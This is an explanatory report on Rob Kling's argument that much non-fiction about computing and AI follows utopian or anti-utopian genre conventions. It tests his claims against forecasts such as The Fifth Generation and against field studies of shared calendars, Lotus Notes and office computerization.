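# Rob Kling on Utopian and Anti-Utopian Stories about Computing

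## Who Kling was and what he argued

Rob Kling (1944–2003) was an American computer scientist who spent most of his career studying what happens when organizations start to use computers. He helped found social informatics, the field that studies information technology in its social setting. In the 1990s he also studied the literature about computing, including forecasts about artificial intelligence, and argued that many books and articles presented as fact follow the conventions of utopian or anti-utopian stories. He thought writers who follow those conventions tend to leave out the social conditions that decide whether a system works and for whom, namely incentives, authority, money, skills and support. He developed this argument in several texts between 1990 and 1996, the last of them a chapter called "Hopes and Horrors".

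### Career

According to *Rob Kling and the Irvine School* (King, 2004), Kling trained in electrical engineering and computer science and did his early research in symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. That research combined planning systems with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. By 1967, while a graduate student at Stanford, he was also writing about the social side of computing. He taught for two years at the University of Wisconsin and moved to the University of California, Irvine in 1973, partly because Julian Feldman, who chaired the computer science department, had agreed to let him pursue social questions there.

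At Irvine he joined Kenneth Kraemer, an architect and city planner by training, and James Danziger, a political scientist, who were studying how local governments used computers. Their main project, URBIS, ran for more than 15 years with funding from the National Science Foundation and combined field visits with surveys of over 5,000 users. Kraemer wanted to know which policies produced good results, and Danziger wanted to know whether computers shifted political power. Kling cared most about how computers changed workers' tasks and the quality of their working lives. King, who worked on URBIS as a graduate student, recalls that Kling had a great deal of interest in how a system actually worked and little in how it was supposed to work. He also calls Kling "a technologist at heart", though the later essays are easy to misread as the complaints of someone who disliked computers.

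In 1996 Kling left for Indiana University, where he directed a Center for Social Informatics. In *What is Social Informatics and Why Does it Matter?* (1999), he defined the field as "the interdisciplinary study of the design, uses and consequences of information technologies", with attention to how those technologies interact with institutions and cultures. Like urban studies or gerontology, the field has a topic but no single method. Part of the reason for the name was that relevant studies were scattered across the journals of computer science, information systems, information science and the social sciences, each with its own vocabulary, and even specialists had trouble finding them. Kling was the main promoter of the term, though Robbin and Day point out in *On Rob Kling* that he did not invent it.

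Much of the field consists of questioning general claims. If a pundit announced that the Web would give the public better information than ever before, Kling would ask when, under what conditions, for whom and for what purpose. The Web may serve a patient choosing a doctor quite differently from one looking for a way to avoid doctors, though both are "seeking information". He admitted that such questions make poor sound bites. The pundits he had in mind, many of them writing in *Wired* magazine, were lively and quick, but relied on anecdotes and bold assertions where he wanted analysis.

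### Four versions of one essay

Kling had made a similar complaint, at greater length, well before he moved to Indiana. The earliest version is *Reading "all about" computerization* (Kling, 1990), a technical report from Irvine dated August 1990. In it, he sorted writing about computerization into five kinds. Computerization means the introduction and use of computer systems in an organization or a society, and the accompanying changes in work and relations. He intended the paper for a conference volume edited by Doug Schuler.

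Part of the argument reached a wider readership the next year in *Computerization and Controversy*, an anthology that Kling edited with Charles Dunlop. Kling (1991), in *Computers & Society*, advertised it on Usenet, the early network of discussion groups, as a 758-page collection of more than 50 articles in seven sections. His list of the controversies it covered began with whether utopian and anti-utopian scenarios are useful for understanding the future. Twelve days later, after someone had praised the futurist Alvin Toffler on another discussion list, Kling (1991), in *Alvin Toffler and Technological Utopianism*, replied on Usenet with several pages from the anthology's first section. He wrote that utopian analysis had some value but was seductive to technologists and dangerous.

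The fullest open version, *Reading "All About" Computerization* (Kling, 1994), appeared in the journal *The Information Society*. Much of it repeats the 1990 report word for word. The old subtitle referred to "five common genres", while the new one was about how genre conventions shape non-fiction, and Kling added several paragraphs explaining this idea. He also slightly softened his criticism of utopian and anti-utopian writing, changing "disastrous flaws" to "crippling limitations". He kept the harsher phrase "a fatal flaw" for the habit of presenting possible social changes as if no others were likely.

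"Hopes and Horrors" followed in the second edition of the anthology, *Computerization and Controversy* (Kling, 1996), which Kling edited alone and enlarged to 78 articles. The chapter does not appear to be openly available, so this report describes the argument of the 1994 article and its predecessors and leaves open what the chapter adds or changes. Robbin and Day cite his 1994 and 1996 writing together as work on "utopian and dystopian stories", which suggests continuity between them.

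### Genre, and why it matters for books sold as fact

In 1994, Kling defined a genre as any body of work with a shared set of conventions, such as horror films or newspaper editorials. Audiences who know the conventions can follow the work with little effort, but the conventions also make some subjects hard to address. An author of romantic comedies, for example, will have trouble writing about boredom or the drawn-out negotiations by which people get by from day to day.

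Kling's comparison with romantic fiction drew on the literary scholar John Cawelti, who had described the "moral fantasy" of the romance as love that triumphs, lasts and overcomes every obstacle. Readers can enjoy that fantasy without treating it as evidence about marriage. Kling thought that utopian writing about computers contains a similar fantasy, and that anti-utopian writing is its tragic counterpart. Both forms limit what an author can teach readers about how computerization is likely to go.

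Kling was concerned with non-fiction authors who claim to describe what computers really do and what will follow from them. He set aside novels, science fiction, and works of ethics and policy recommendation because their authors don't claim to describe the world literally. Other scholars had already shown how conventions shape factual writing, including Gaye Tuchman on news reporting and John Van Maanen on ethnography, the close description of a group by someone who has spent time among its members. Kling applied the idea to writing about computers. He said he had found that even scholars and professionals often fail to notice the conventions in what they read. That is plausible, but it is his impression, since he reported no survey of readers.

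In his 1990 paper, Kling excluded fiction but then named George Orwell's novel *1984* as representative of the anti-utopian genre. The 1994 version omits that sentence.

### The five genres

Technological utopianism is analysis in which the use of a particular technology brings about a good society. The technology can be computers, nuclear power, or small-scale, low-energy equipment. The term describes the analysis rather than the technology, so a pocket computer that understands speech is not itself utopian, however astonishing. Kling credits the genre with giving people hope and a sense of direction, but says its authors exaggerate how likely and how easy the good changes are.

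For Kling, whether a writer was a technological utopian depended on how the writer explained cause and effect, and optimism alone was not enough. *The Centrality of Organizations in the Computerization of Society* (Kling, 1996), a draft of another chapter for the second edition, discusses Michael Scott Morton, an MIT management professor who had high hopes for what information technology could do for managers. Kling distinguished him from the technological utopians because he treated technology as enabling change rather than as a simple cause of it. Scott Morton had also observed that few firms had so far gained broad benefits from the technology.

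Technological anti-utopianism, also called dystopian writing, is analysis in which a broad family of technologies produces a harsher society. In the 1991 anthology, Kling had described that society as "relentlessly harsh, destructive, and miserable"; by 1994 he described it only as harsher and more destructive, so more books fit the definition. He valued the genre as a counterweight to the optimists, but it can encourage despair and inaction because it shows readers a bad outcome and no way to avoid it. Kling faulted both genres for how their authors handle conflict, people's skills, the problems that technology creates, and inevitability.

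The other three genres rest on observation. Social realism is Kling's name for writing, usually by journalists or ethnographers, that reports in close detail how computers are used in real settings. One of his examples is a study of school computing by Karen Sheingold, Jan Hawkins and Cynthia Char, who watched two girls split a programming exercise so that one did all the thinking and the other did the typing. This was an efficient way to finish the exercise but a poor way for both girls to learn. Such detail is the genre's strength, but its weakness is particularism, meaning that its writers seldom draw out ideas that would apply to a different technology or place.

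In Kling's scheme, social theory is writing that develops or tests concepts that apply beyond one setting. An example is the "web models" he developed with Walt Scacchi, which treat a computer system as including both the equipment and the skills, support, earlier commitments and political interests its operation depends on. A good theory offers a short explanation that an investigator can apply to other cases, but its specialized vocabulary and abstraction put off most readers.

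Kling uses the term "analytical reduction" for studies that examine a few defined concepts or measured variables. Starr Roxanne Hiltz, for example, gave questionnaires to users of four computer conferencing systems before and after a period of use, and combined four of the questions into a measure of productivity. On all four systems, improvement correlated most strongly with whether people had expected the system to make them more productive. Such studies test a concept systematically, but variables are poor at recording rare but important events or how people's understanding shifts over time, and non-specialists find the results hard to understand.

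Kling treated all five as ideal types and said that mixtures are common. To classify a doubtful case, he suggested in 1990 looking for what an author in that mood would tend to leave out. A reader can check whether a book about problems allows that things could go well and describes the conditions under which they would, or how carefully a book about benefits identifies what could go wrong and why. This test is probably the most usable part of the essay, since anyone can apply it to a new forecast without accepting the rest of the scheme.

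He also became more critical of the genres he preferred. In 1990 he described the social realist's unspoken promise to the reader as "I will tell you how it really is". In 1994 he reworded it as a promise to tell what the author had seen, and warned that realists may leave out whatever does not fit a tidy story. He added that theorists tend to play down events that their key concepts cannot account for. These changes make his argument more consistent, because if conventions limit every kind of writing, they also limit the ones he preferred.

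### The thesis

Kling argued that utopian and anti-utopian analyses are legitimate speculation but the least reliable guides to what will happen, and that they dominate what technologists read.

Utopian and anti-utopian stories are legitimate because they help people explore the limits of the possible, but they are unreliable because what is possible can differ greatly from what is usual. In a footnote in the 1990 report, Kling gives the example of jet planes. They make it possible for a family to eat dinner in a different time zone every night next week, though almost every family will eat all its dinners in the same one. Jet planes are still useful, but someone who predicted family life only from what they can do would have been badly wrong.

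The two genres were not equally common. Kling said that anti-utopian books were few in the United States, and he thought utopian writing was the most influential kind among North American technologists. He expected it to stay ahead through the 1990s because most authors would be champions of some technology or allies of its champions, and because computer science departments and funding agencies had large budgets to justify. Observational studies portray a more ambiguous world and appeal less to the imagination. Some technologists dismissed them as "primarily anecdotal", and journals such as *Science* and *Scientific American* rarely printed them. Kling found it ironic that computing, often promoted as an instrument of knowledge, had such an unreliable literature. He may well be right about all this, but he gave no count of articles or readers, so his claim that utopian writing dominated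 rests on his wide reading and his judgement.

Kling explicitly rejected the idea that readers need an even mixture of hope and fear. "Life is more than a balance between romance and tragedy," he wrote, and he noted that neither form often shows people negotiating their way through a difficult problem. Mixing the two would not add that negotiation. He also did not want to call the utopian genres ideology and the observational ones science, since scientific writing makes ideological assumptions too and a blatantly ideological book can contain true claims.

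Kling wanted more credible accounts grounded in observation, and more variety among them. He did not expect any one genre to answer every question, and he did not believe that anyone could write without conventions. He conceded that social realism had a serious gap, because it had no systematic way to study powerful technologies that nobody was using yet, which are usually the ones forecasts are about. He was drawn to the idea of a new genre that would combine the detail of social realism with the utopians' interest in the future, but in 1994 he only suggested it.

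## Kling's reading of forecasts about computers and AI

Kling supported his argument by quoting books and articles about computers and commenting on what they left out. His main example from AI was *The Fifth Generation*, a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Pamela McCorduck, a science writer. They described a ten-year Japanese project to build computers that could reason and understand speech, and urged the United States to mount its own effort.

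### Forecasts of a better society

Feigenbaum and McCorduck call themselves "utopian". In a closing passage that Kling quotes, they say the word can mean something "that we desire as a human good". They link their hopes for expert systems, which apply a specialist's knowledge to a narrow problem, to Adam Smith's vision of a society rich enough to free people from dependence. They also speculate about AI in medicine, library searches, home life and care of the elderly. Kling objects that they describe how the technology might help a person under ideal conditions but ignore the social conditions under which people would be likely to use it.

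Kling made a similar complaint about Vannevar Bush's 1940s vision of the "memex", a desk-sized machine for following trails through a huge archive of documents. He admired the vision, especially since most scientists then thought of computers as fast calculators, but objected that it depended on everyone cooperating to make things work. Douglas Engelbart later built systems inspired by Bush at the Stanford Research Institute, and inventions such as the mouse and hypertext reached the market in the 1980s. In a footnote to the 1990 report, Kling remarked that people mostly used these inventions for routine jobs like editing memos, and that Engelbart's team seemed to have done little to help the diplomats and executives it had in mind solve practical problems. If he was right, most of the social side of the vision did not come about even though the technology was built.

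The clearest example of the pattern is Frank Derfler's 1989 review of group scheduling software for *PC Magazine*. Derfler observed that the best program is "utterly useless" if people don't keep their personal calendars current, and recommended a calendar that pops up while the user is running another program. Kling thought this was a valid point about software, but Derfler had not addressed the interesting question of why staff would comply with managers' demands to keep the system up to date. The article was titled "Imposing Efficiency", but Derfler never said who would impose it or how.

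In *The Third Wave* (1980), Toffler argued that computers were changing society as much as the shift from farming to industry had, and that they were giving intelligence to the "dead" environment around us. Kling credited him with raising important questions about how people get and handle information. But he thought Toffler assumed that administrators and purchasing agents would share his enthusiasm, and that Toffler ignored cost when many small colleges could not afford adequate computing. In the commentary from the 1991 anthology, Kling noted that Toffler's chapter on the "intelligent environment" had only one paragraph about possible problems.

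Toffler's examples were also one-sided. He cited The Source, a commercial messaging service, as a sign of the new information environment. Kling replied that the same environment included television news chopped into segments of 30 to 90 seconds, and that there was some evidence of rising functional illiteracy. His reply is fair but limited, because it counters one selection of examples with another. Neither man established whether people were becoming better informed overall.

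Kling quoted two respected scholars of information systems, Detmar Straub and James Wetherbe, to show that Toffler's picture was still current. In 1989 they described the office of the late 1990s, where "intelligent devices that speak, listen, or interact" with professionals would help determine what needed doing and how. The staff would deal with other departments, customers and suppliers "with little effort and without human intervention". Kling compared this office to a spaceship staffed with robots and said little more about it. He was working from one paragraph of an eleven-page article, and Straub and Wetherbe may have discussed costs and conflicts elsewhere in it.

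### Forecasts of a harsher society

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, was Kling's main example of an anti-utopian writer. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he called the computer "an instrument for the destruction of history". His example was a data bank of current events at *The New York Times*, which would hold only what was easily available as a by-product of typesetting. He feared that as more people relied on it, whatever the system left out would stop counting as fact. He predicted that someone would soon build a "supersystem" from which historians would draw conclusions about what had really happened.

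Kling took Weizenbaum's warning seriously and strengthened it. Reporters tend to rely on official sources, so a story about a new university curriculum is more likely to quote deans than students, and nothing in a database would alert a busy user to that bias. But Weizenbaum mentioned no benefit of such databases and no circumstances in which they would be harmless. Professional historians, for instance, are strict about checking events against original documents, and Kling thought they might be less likely than other professionals or students to depend entirely on the database.

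In a 1986 article, Abbe Mowshowitz argued that office automation applied the lessons of the factory. Large offices had already reorganized clerical work this way, and he expected many professionals and managers to lose autonomy next, with their work split into fragments and computers monitoring them. He was following Harry Braverman, who had argued that managers under capitalism use new technology to tighten their control over labor. Kling valued this argument because it identified someone with a motive for computerizing, which the utopians seldom did. But he thought it incomplete, because managers also computerize to control other expensive resources or to improve their products.

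Mowshowitz also did not consider that professionals might have enough power to resist, or that some had used computers to make their own jobs more interesting. He dismissed studies of such variation as concerned with "minutiae". Kling considered the variation central and thought researchers should use those studies to determine whether computers had degraded office work.

### The four faults

Kling identified four weaknesses that he thought utopian and anti-utopian writers shared, though they usually erred in opposite directions.

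The utopians describe a world without serious conflict, while the anti-utopians describe one side dominating another that barely resists. In most real conflicts, Kling wrote, coalitions are complicated and the intensity varies with place and time. Even people who succeeded in putting utopian ideals into practice had to fight for them, as in the American and French revolutions and the civil rights marches and sit-ins. He criticized John Sculley, the former chairman of Apple, for presenting the Renaissance, a bloody period, as an example of peaceful change through technology. Sculley had credited the printing press with the Renaissance and suggested that computers could bring about a similar transformation through education.

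Utopian writers also portray people as having whatever skills they need. Anti-utopian accounts vary more. In some, an elite controls the important knowledge, while in Weizenbaum's account of "incomprehensible systems" nobody has it. Kling thought both groups rarely described the ordinary situation, in which people can do some tasks well, muddle through others with help from a co-worker, and stay confused about a few.

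When technology causes a problem, the utopian remedy is more technology. Kling's example was Buckminster Fuller, the inventor and designer, who preferred building safer cars to teaching people to drive cautiously. Fuller's preference is not much of an error, since a safer car still protects a careless driver. A better example from Kling is the enthusiasts for computers in schools, who talked about what the machines could do and left out crowded classes, weak teachers, and schools that spent much of their effort on keeping students in line. Anti-utopians tended to understate the value of new technology.

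Kling's last complaint was that writers in both genres suggest the effects they foresee are virtually certain once a technology spreads. This fault probably matters most, because a writer who states the conditions for an outcome has to say who must agree to it, who must learn what, and who must pay, and so has to address the other three faults. People with doubts about a technology can also believe it is inevitable. In her memoir *This Could Be Important*, McCorduck (2019) recalled that she began as a friendly skeptic and slowly came to believe that AI was inevitable. By then her optimism came with "some grave misgivings".

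Kling thought both genres had value despite these faults. Their simple accounts of cause and effect make them easy to understand, which he called both their greatest strength and a source of their limitations. He cited a history of the 1930s whose authors concluded that faith in the machine had helped hold a "badly shattered nation together" but had also encouraged people to deny problems they could already foresee. He also thought that both hopeful and fearful speculation could inform decisions about how much to invest in a technology and how to regulate it.

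### Four questions for an intelligent newspaper

It is easy to apply Kling's four headings in turn to a single forecast from *The Fifth Generation*, though Kling did not do this himself. Weizenbaum quoted several of the book's forecasts in a review for The New York Review of Books in October 1983. He loathed the book, so the quotations are a hostile reader's selection.

The most striking speculation is a "geriatric robot" that bathes and feeds its owner and never tires of the same old stories. Six weeks later, Feigenbaum and McCorduck argued over it with Weizenbaum in the letters column. Feigenbaum and McCorduck called the robot "an obvious sendup". Weizenbaum answered that someone could and would build one, and that it fitted naturally into the world the rest of the book described. Kling listed help for the elderly among the book's speculations without mentioning this dispute. If he had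 the robot in mind, he was treating as a forecast something Feigenbaum and McCorduck said was a joke, and sorting texts by genre requires some agreement about which passages are serious.

As quoted in The New York Review of Books, Feigenbaum and McCorduck describe an "intelligent newspaper", a news-gathering system that its owner trains in a "none-too-arduous process". The owner tells it which topics matter, which sources to trust, which dissenting opinions to include, and when to keep quiet. Or it can work out the owner's interests from what he or she reads. If something makes the owner angry, it may collect information on the subject and name groups organized for or against it.

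The passage describes no conflict, only an owner and an obedient machine. Publishers, advertisers and the groups on those lists might all want something different from the machine. Weizenbaum added that the police could use the same system to find out who was angry about what.

The authors assume that readers have the skill to judge which sources deserve trust before the training starts, but making that judgment is a large part of what makes following the news difficult. The version that learns by watching removes this burden, though it also weakens the promise that the reader will be the editor.

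Feigenbaum and McCorduck deserve some credit for mentioning dissenting opinions, which shows they had noticed a new problem, the risk of a newspaper that only agrees with its reader. But their remedy was an optional setting, which doesn't help a reader who doesn't want to hear dissent.

They mostly write as if the newspaper's abilities were inevitable, saying it "will" know and understand, though they are more tentative about what it may gather. Kling might have preferred a forecast that such a newspaper will serve readers well if they pay for it themselves, can see why they were shown a story, and can stop others from inspecting the information it has collected about them. That forecast would be less exciting, but someone could check whether its conditions held.

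The exercise produces a list of things to investigate, but it doesn't show that the forecast was wrong.

### Objections and alternatives

Kling said, plausibly, that he could have examined any number of other visions, but he gave no rule for choosing his examples and reported no check on whether a second reader would classify them the same way. Some are hard to classify. David Burnham based *The Rise of the Computer State* on dozens of interviews about real data systems, but Kling found a strong anti-utopian strain in it, partly because Burnham saw nothing worthwhile in a system for tracing parents who avoided paying child support. Kling's judgement is reasonable, but another reader could call the book good reporting with a strong opinion. Kling's examples show that the conventions exist and how they work, but not how common they are.

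The genre of a forecast also doesn't settle whether it is true. An author can write breathlessly, ignore every social condition, and still be right. In *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*, John McCarthy (1983), one of the founders of AI, assessed the same book differently. He expected the Japanese project to succeed at building parallel machines because he considered that straightforward engineering. He was doubtful about common-sense reasoning because it needed fundamental discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited the project and asked who was working on common sense, the answer was "no-one". That answer was better evidence about whether the project would meet its goals than the label "utopian" could have been. Some of his doubts were social, however. He thought engineers on three-year loan from computer companies were probably the wrong people for the problem, and he worried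 that under a single government plan the group with the best political skills might get its ideas adopted.

Kling also had to defend the scheme in public after he posted the article, about 1,420 lines long, to Usenet on 17 June 1991. Within days, a reader named Paul Eggert posted a summary and review and then, on request, six other ways to sort writing about computers. Eggert suggested asking whether the audience is expert, whether the writer is, and whether the subject is what a system should do, how it does it, or how anyone knows it works. He also suggested separating short-term from long-term views and technology-driven from market-driven work, and asking who the sponsor is.

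About two hours later, Kling (1991) replied in *Re: Summary and review* that these questions were useful for some purposes but gave little insight into what an approach can and cannot establish. He also complained that Eggert had misreported him as objecting to too much detail in social realism, when he considered the detail its strength.

Kling was right that Eggert's questions do not reveal much about a writer's assumptions, but he was too quick to dismiss the one about sponsors. Feigenbaum had co-founded two companies that sold AI software, as Weizenbaum pointed out in his review. A reader of *The Fifth Generation* would want to know that, and Kling's four headings don't cover it.

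A sharper criticism survives as a quotation in Huff (1991), *Re: Writings on Computers and Society*. A reviewer, almost certainly Eggert, wrote that Kling favored social theory and analytical reduction, fields to which Kling had contributed, but gave little evidence that such work produced new insights. The reviewer said its authors "merely restate commonsense ideas using academic jargon". Chuck Huff replied that common sense can explain either side of a question equally well. It can be used to predict that computers will isolate people, who see only a screen, or that computers will connect them to people they would never otherwise meet. Research can identify the conditions under which each is likely. That is a good answer to the charge of jargon, but Kling's preference for observation still needs support from what the observers found.

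Roger Clarke, a consultant and academic in Canberra, raised a different difficulty in *Instrumentalist Futurism* (1997), his response to a 1997 version of the scheme that Kling had written with Roberta Lamb. Clarke pointed out that nobody can observe a technology that does not exist yet, so the observational genres are severely limited as guides to the future. Kling had conceded much the same about social realism. Clarke's solution was to write pairs of scenarios, a "high road" showing the attractions of a technology and a "low road" showing its dangers, and to present both as feasible without predicting either. He and a colleague had used this approach with consulting clients, and he had published work in a similar spirit on chip cards in banking and identification. He wanted readers to ask which factors would lead to one outcome or the other, and what they could do about it.

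Clarke's method of presenting two futures counters the impression of inevitability better than anything in the books Kling criticized, because readers can't mistake either future for the only one. It doesn't automatically solve the other problems, since an author could write a cheerful story in which everyone cooperates and a grim one in which nobody resists, and both would leave out the bargaining in between. The method works only if the author explains what would lead to one future rather than the other, and Clarke offered no evidence that clients who read such pairs made better decisions.

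Ronald Day, co-author of *On Rob Kling*, read the genre essays as criticism of language. Kling often said that research on computing should rest on empirical evidence, but in these essays he interpreted texts, much as a scholar in the humanities would, without counting words or measuring anything. Day thought that questioning the stories professionals learn about technology was central to Kling's work, and that it could open up futures those stories had ruled out. But he also thought Kling had not taken the approach far enough. Other scholars had read documents more closely and traced how a word like "information" acquired its modern meaning, while Kling mostly compared what people claimed for computers with what computers did in use.

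## What studies of computers in use showed

Kling used field research, some of it his own and much of it by others, to compare claims about computers with what computers did in use. He hoped such research would correct a habit of thought that Kling and Scacchi (1982) had described. Writers with this habit ignore an organization's setting and history and infer social effects directly from technical features, assuming, for example, that faster data flows lead to faster and better decisions. If Kling was right that social conditions determine the outcome, similar software should succeed in some workplaces and fail in others, depending on who gains from using it.

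### Shared calendars

The simplest case is the group scheduling software that Derfler reviewed in 1989. The person calling a meeting enters a list of names, and the program checks their calendars and finds a time when they are all free. According to Kling, Derfler described the best of these packages as dreams come true for busy professionals and managers.

*Why CSCW Applications Fail* (Grudin 1988) explained why so few people used electronic calendars. (CSCW stands for computer-supported cooperative work.) Jonathan Grudin, then a researcher at MCC in Austin, Texas, relied on data Ehrlich had published in 1987 rather than on his own fieldwork. The data showed that electronic calendars worked well for managers and executives whose secretaries maintained them. People without secretaries were much less likely to keep one. If a manager used the software to schedule a meeting with them, it would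 treat their empty calendars as free time and book an hour when they were busy. Managers were hard to schedule too, because their free time was "never really free", and a manager could reject the whole system after someone filled an open hour without asking.

The person who called the meeting benefited, while subordinates had to maintain calendars they didn't otherwise want. Grudin thought product developers missed this because the managers who approved the product could easily see its value to people like themselves. He found a similar imbalance in recorded voice messages, which are quick to speak but slow to listen to and impossible to skim. Companies will retrain or replace staff to make a large, expensive system work, but he doubted that any would do so for a calendar.

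Kling cited a 1989 article by Grudin with nearly the same title. He admired it for describing a "political economy of effort", in which some people can create work for others, and used it to show what Derfler had left out.

Several years later, however, people in similar workplaces were routinely using shared calendars. In *Discretionary Adoption of Group Support Software*, Palen and Grudin (2017) describe research from the mid-1990s at Microsoft and Sun Microsystems. Leysia Palen interviewed five people during a three-month internship at Microsoft and twelve more at Sun. She and Grudin then surveyed about 3,000 employees at each company by email, and about 30% replied at Microsoft and 50% at Sun. Because calendar users were probably more likely to reply, they also asked how many of the respondents' co-workers kept an electronic calendar, and conservatively estimated that at least 75% did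 at both companies. In Ehrlich's data, only about one in four employees below the rank of manager had used one.

Management had not ordered anyone to use the calendars. By then everyone was on one company network, and the calendars were tied to email, so people who didn't use them kept getting invitations from people who did. At Microsoft, 74% of respondents said these invitations had played a part in their decision to start. The software had also become more useful to the people keeping the calendars. Automatic reminders mattered to 93% of Microsoft's developers, who had once had the least reason to keep a calendar, but to only 60% of its administrative assistants.

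Derfler had not said who would impose the efficiency. At Microsoft and Sun, colleagues mostly did. About half of the respondents at Sun and 59% of those at Microsoft felt at least some pressure from their peers. Some employees also pressed their managers, and one wrote that a manager who refused to use the calendar "drives me nuts".

These results support Derfler more than Kling did. Palen and Grudin list ease of access, which Derfler had stressed, among the main reasons people adopted the software, and small obstacles put people off. But the automatic choice of a meeting time, the feature that made the software sound clever, was useful mainly for very large meetings. For ordinary ones, people looked at each other's calendars and proposed a time themselves.

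Overall, the calendar research supports Kling's view that incentives matter, but it also suggests that social conditions are hard to separate from technical ones. Employees' incentives changed partly because the software and networks had improved.

### Lotus Notes at a consulting firm

Lotus Notes, a more ambitious product than a calendar, let people in different offices exchange messages and build shared databases of documents. In the *Fortune* article "Groupware Goes Boom", which Kling excerpted in his anthology, the journalist David Kirkpatrick wrote that such tools "virtually compel companies to reengineer themselves". He expected them to spread power by giving lower-level workers information that only senior managers had been able to see, and he thought the people near the top were understandably upset. He speculated about how the accounting firm Price Waterhouse might be using the 10,000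 copies it had licensed in 1991. Kling joked that junior staff would be keen to read their superiors' memos about executive pay and planned layoffs.

For *Learning from Notes* (1992), Wanda Orlikowski, a professor at MIT, studied how one office of a large consulting firm that she called Alpha began using Notes. Kling reports that many people believed it was a regional office of Price Waterhouse. The study ran from February 1991, before the office had Notes, to June, during its early use. Orlikowski conducted 91 interviews of about an hour each, 59 with consultants and their administrators and 32 with the firm's technology staff. She also read office documents and sat in on meetings and training classes.

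Alpha's chief information officer decided after trying Notes for a few days that it was "a breakthrough technology". He wanted to "blast Notes through our organization" without pilots or a lengthy evaluation, and expected people to gradually change how they worked once they had it. Many of them had no idea what it was. One asked whether it was a new version of 1-2-3, the Lotus spreadsheet, and others had learned of the purchase from *The Wall Street Journal*. The training was either a video and workbook or up to four hours of class, and it treated Notes much like a program for one person working alone.

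The consultants also had good reasons not to learn more. Alpha judged them on the hours they could bill to clients, and nobody could say which client should pay for time spent on Notes. Those below the top rank of principal competed for a few promotions under an "up or out" system. "I'm trying to develop an area of expertise that makes me stand out," one said, adding that if he shared it, someone else would get the credit. The consultants used Notes for email, which was popular, and for moving files and looking things up, but did little to share what they knew through it.

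Two groups at Alpha did not face this competition. The principals had secure positions and were more willing to think about the interests of the whole firm, and the technology staff used Notes to trade solutions to technical problems. Kling emphasized that the partners and support staff were the most willing to learn Notes and share information, while the associates, his term for the consultants competing for promotion, held back. He pointed out that this was the opposite of Kirkpatrick's claim about who would welcome the software.

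Kling's summary slightly simplifies Orlikowski's evidence. Some principals were skeptical about the cost, and one wanted to keep certain client information from managers because they might leave for a competitor. This seems similar to the unease Kirkpatrick expected near the top. The comparison with the technology staff is useful but can't isolate the effect of rewards, since they also understood Notes far better than the consultants did. The consultants had both poor training and bad incentives, and Orlikowski blamed both. Still, better training alone probably wouldn't have persuaded an ambitious consultant to share expertise that might win a promotion.

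Orlikowski warned that she had seen only the first months in one office and that people's experience could change. Palen and Grudin later noted that use of Notes at Alpha continued. Orlikowski's study is therefore strong evidence against Kirkpatrick's idea that the software would force a company to reorganize, at least quickly, but it doesn't show that Notes failed at Alpha.

### The cost of making systems work

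Kling's example of an expensive failure, Bank of America, came from an article by the journalist Douglas Frantz. Frantz reported that the bank spent $60 million trying to make a $20 million computer system for managing trusts work, then abandoned it. As Kling read the article, authority in the bank was fragmented, managers disagreed about computerization projects, and different groups depended on the same staff for incompatible tasks. Kling paired Frantz's article with one by Barnaby Feder about Wells Fargo, another California bank, where computer purchases seemed to fit the firm's purposes neatly and everyone sounded cheerful.

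One article about a failed project can't show that internal politics caused the failure, since another bank might have had the same divisions and a working system. Kling expected readers to dismiss the two articles as "only cases of two banks". He said that Bank of America's experience was not unique and that many projects fall between the two cases. These projects work in the end, but take longer, cost more and cause more disruption than their advocates had hoped. He also thought the published record was too favorable, because managers are embarrassed when projects go badly and few professional articles describe what happened. This is probably true, and it makes the real failure rate harder to know.

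Kling reports that Henry Jay Becker estimated the annual cost of school computing in which students and teachers use networks to collaborate and find information. The estimate was about $550 per student for equipment and about $1,400 for staff support beyond the usual classroom teacher. A school that budgets only for equipment would therefore cover less than a third of the cost.

### Did computers degrade office work?

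Kling applied the same standard to the pessimists. Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) is based on her observations of offices and the control room of a paper factory, so it looks like social realism. Kling called the book daunting and serious, and its descriptions of how it feels to work with computers "vivid and often brilliant". But in all of her office cases, computers made the work worse, and he thought this revealed an underlying anti-utopian argument. He wrote that research on white-collar work as a whole showed no such uniform result, and that Zuboff had ignored many of the conditions that affected the outcome.

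He cited a chapter for this that he and Suzanne Iacono had published in 1989, and gave no figures in the 1994 article. In another 1989 study, Kling, Iacono and two colleagues identified one of the conditions. People reported better working lives in groups where training and help with computing were best developed. This variation between groups is the kind of evidence Kling needed, though people describing their own jobs may overlook changes they have got used to.

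Mowshowitz was among those who feared that managers would use computers to watch professional staff, and Sun's calendars offer a small test of that fear. Sun's default setting let everyone on the network read everyone else's appointments in full, and 82% of users left it that way. Outsiders often wondered whether this would lead to surveillance or micromanagement. Palen and Grudin report that abuse was rare or absent, and explain that harsh managers would have made people reluctant to keep their calendars, which would have made the system useless. The result refutes the claim that the technology always leads to monitoring. It offers little reassurance to people with less power, though, because a clerk whose computer counts keystrokes can't opt out the way Sun's engineers could stop filling in their calendars if they disliked the consequences.

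### Why the hopeful accounts spread anyway

In a 1988 article about computerization movements, Kling and Iacono offered an explanation for why the optimistic story was popular even though field studies so often complicated it. These movements are loose alliances of advocates who promote a kind of computing as the means to a better social order. Kling and Iacono developed the idea in several later papers. Their five main examples were urban information systems, artificial intelligence, computer-based education, office automation and personal computing.

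Hara and Rosenbaum (2007), in *Revising the Conceptualization of Computerization Movements*, summarize how computerization movements work. Organizations in a movement raise money, hold meetings, recruit members and supply respected leaders. Advocates, researchers, journalists and vendors create a shared account of what problem the technology solves and what counts as solving it. People in very different organizations can then adapt this account to their own situations without checking whether it is true. Iacono and Kling warned that the public account can "misrepresent actual practice for long periods of time".

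Kling and Iacono identified five beliefs that computerization movements share: that computing is central to a reformed world; that better computing can reform it further; that more computing is better than less, with no limit on where it is appropriate; that nobody loses from computerization; and that uncooperative people are the main barrier to reform.

Grudin's subordinates, who had to keep calendars for someone else's benefit, are a counterexample to the belief that nobody loses. The belief about uncooperative people does more to keep a movement going, because it lets enthusiasts treat failure as evidence of resistance. An enthusiast could blame Alpha's consultants, when they were responding sensibly to how their firm paid and promoted them. Alpha also had a small movement of its own. The chief information officer gave talks to principals and managers around the firm, and his technology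 staff complained that his "evangelism" created demand faster than they could install the software, let alone explain it.

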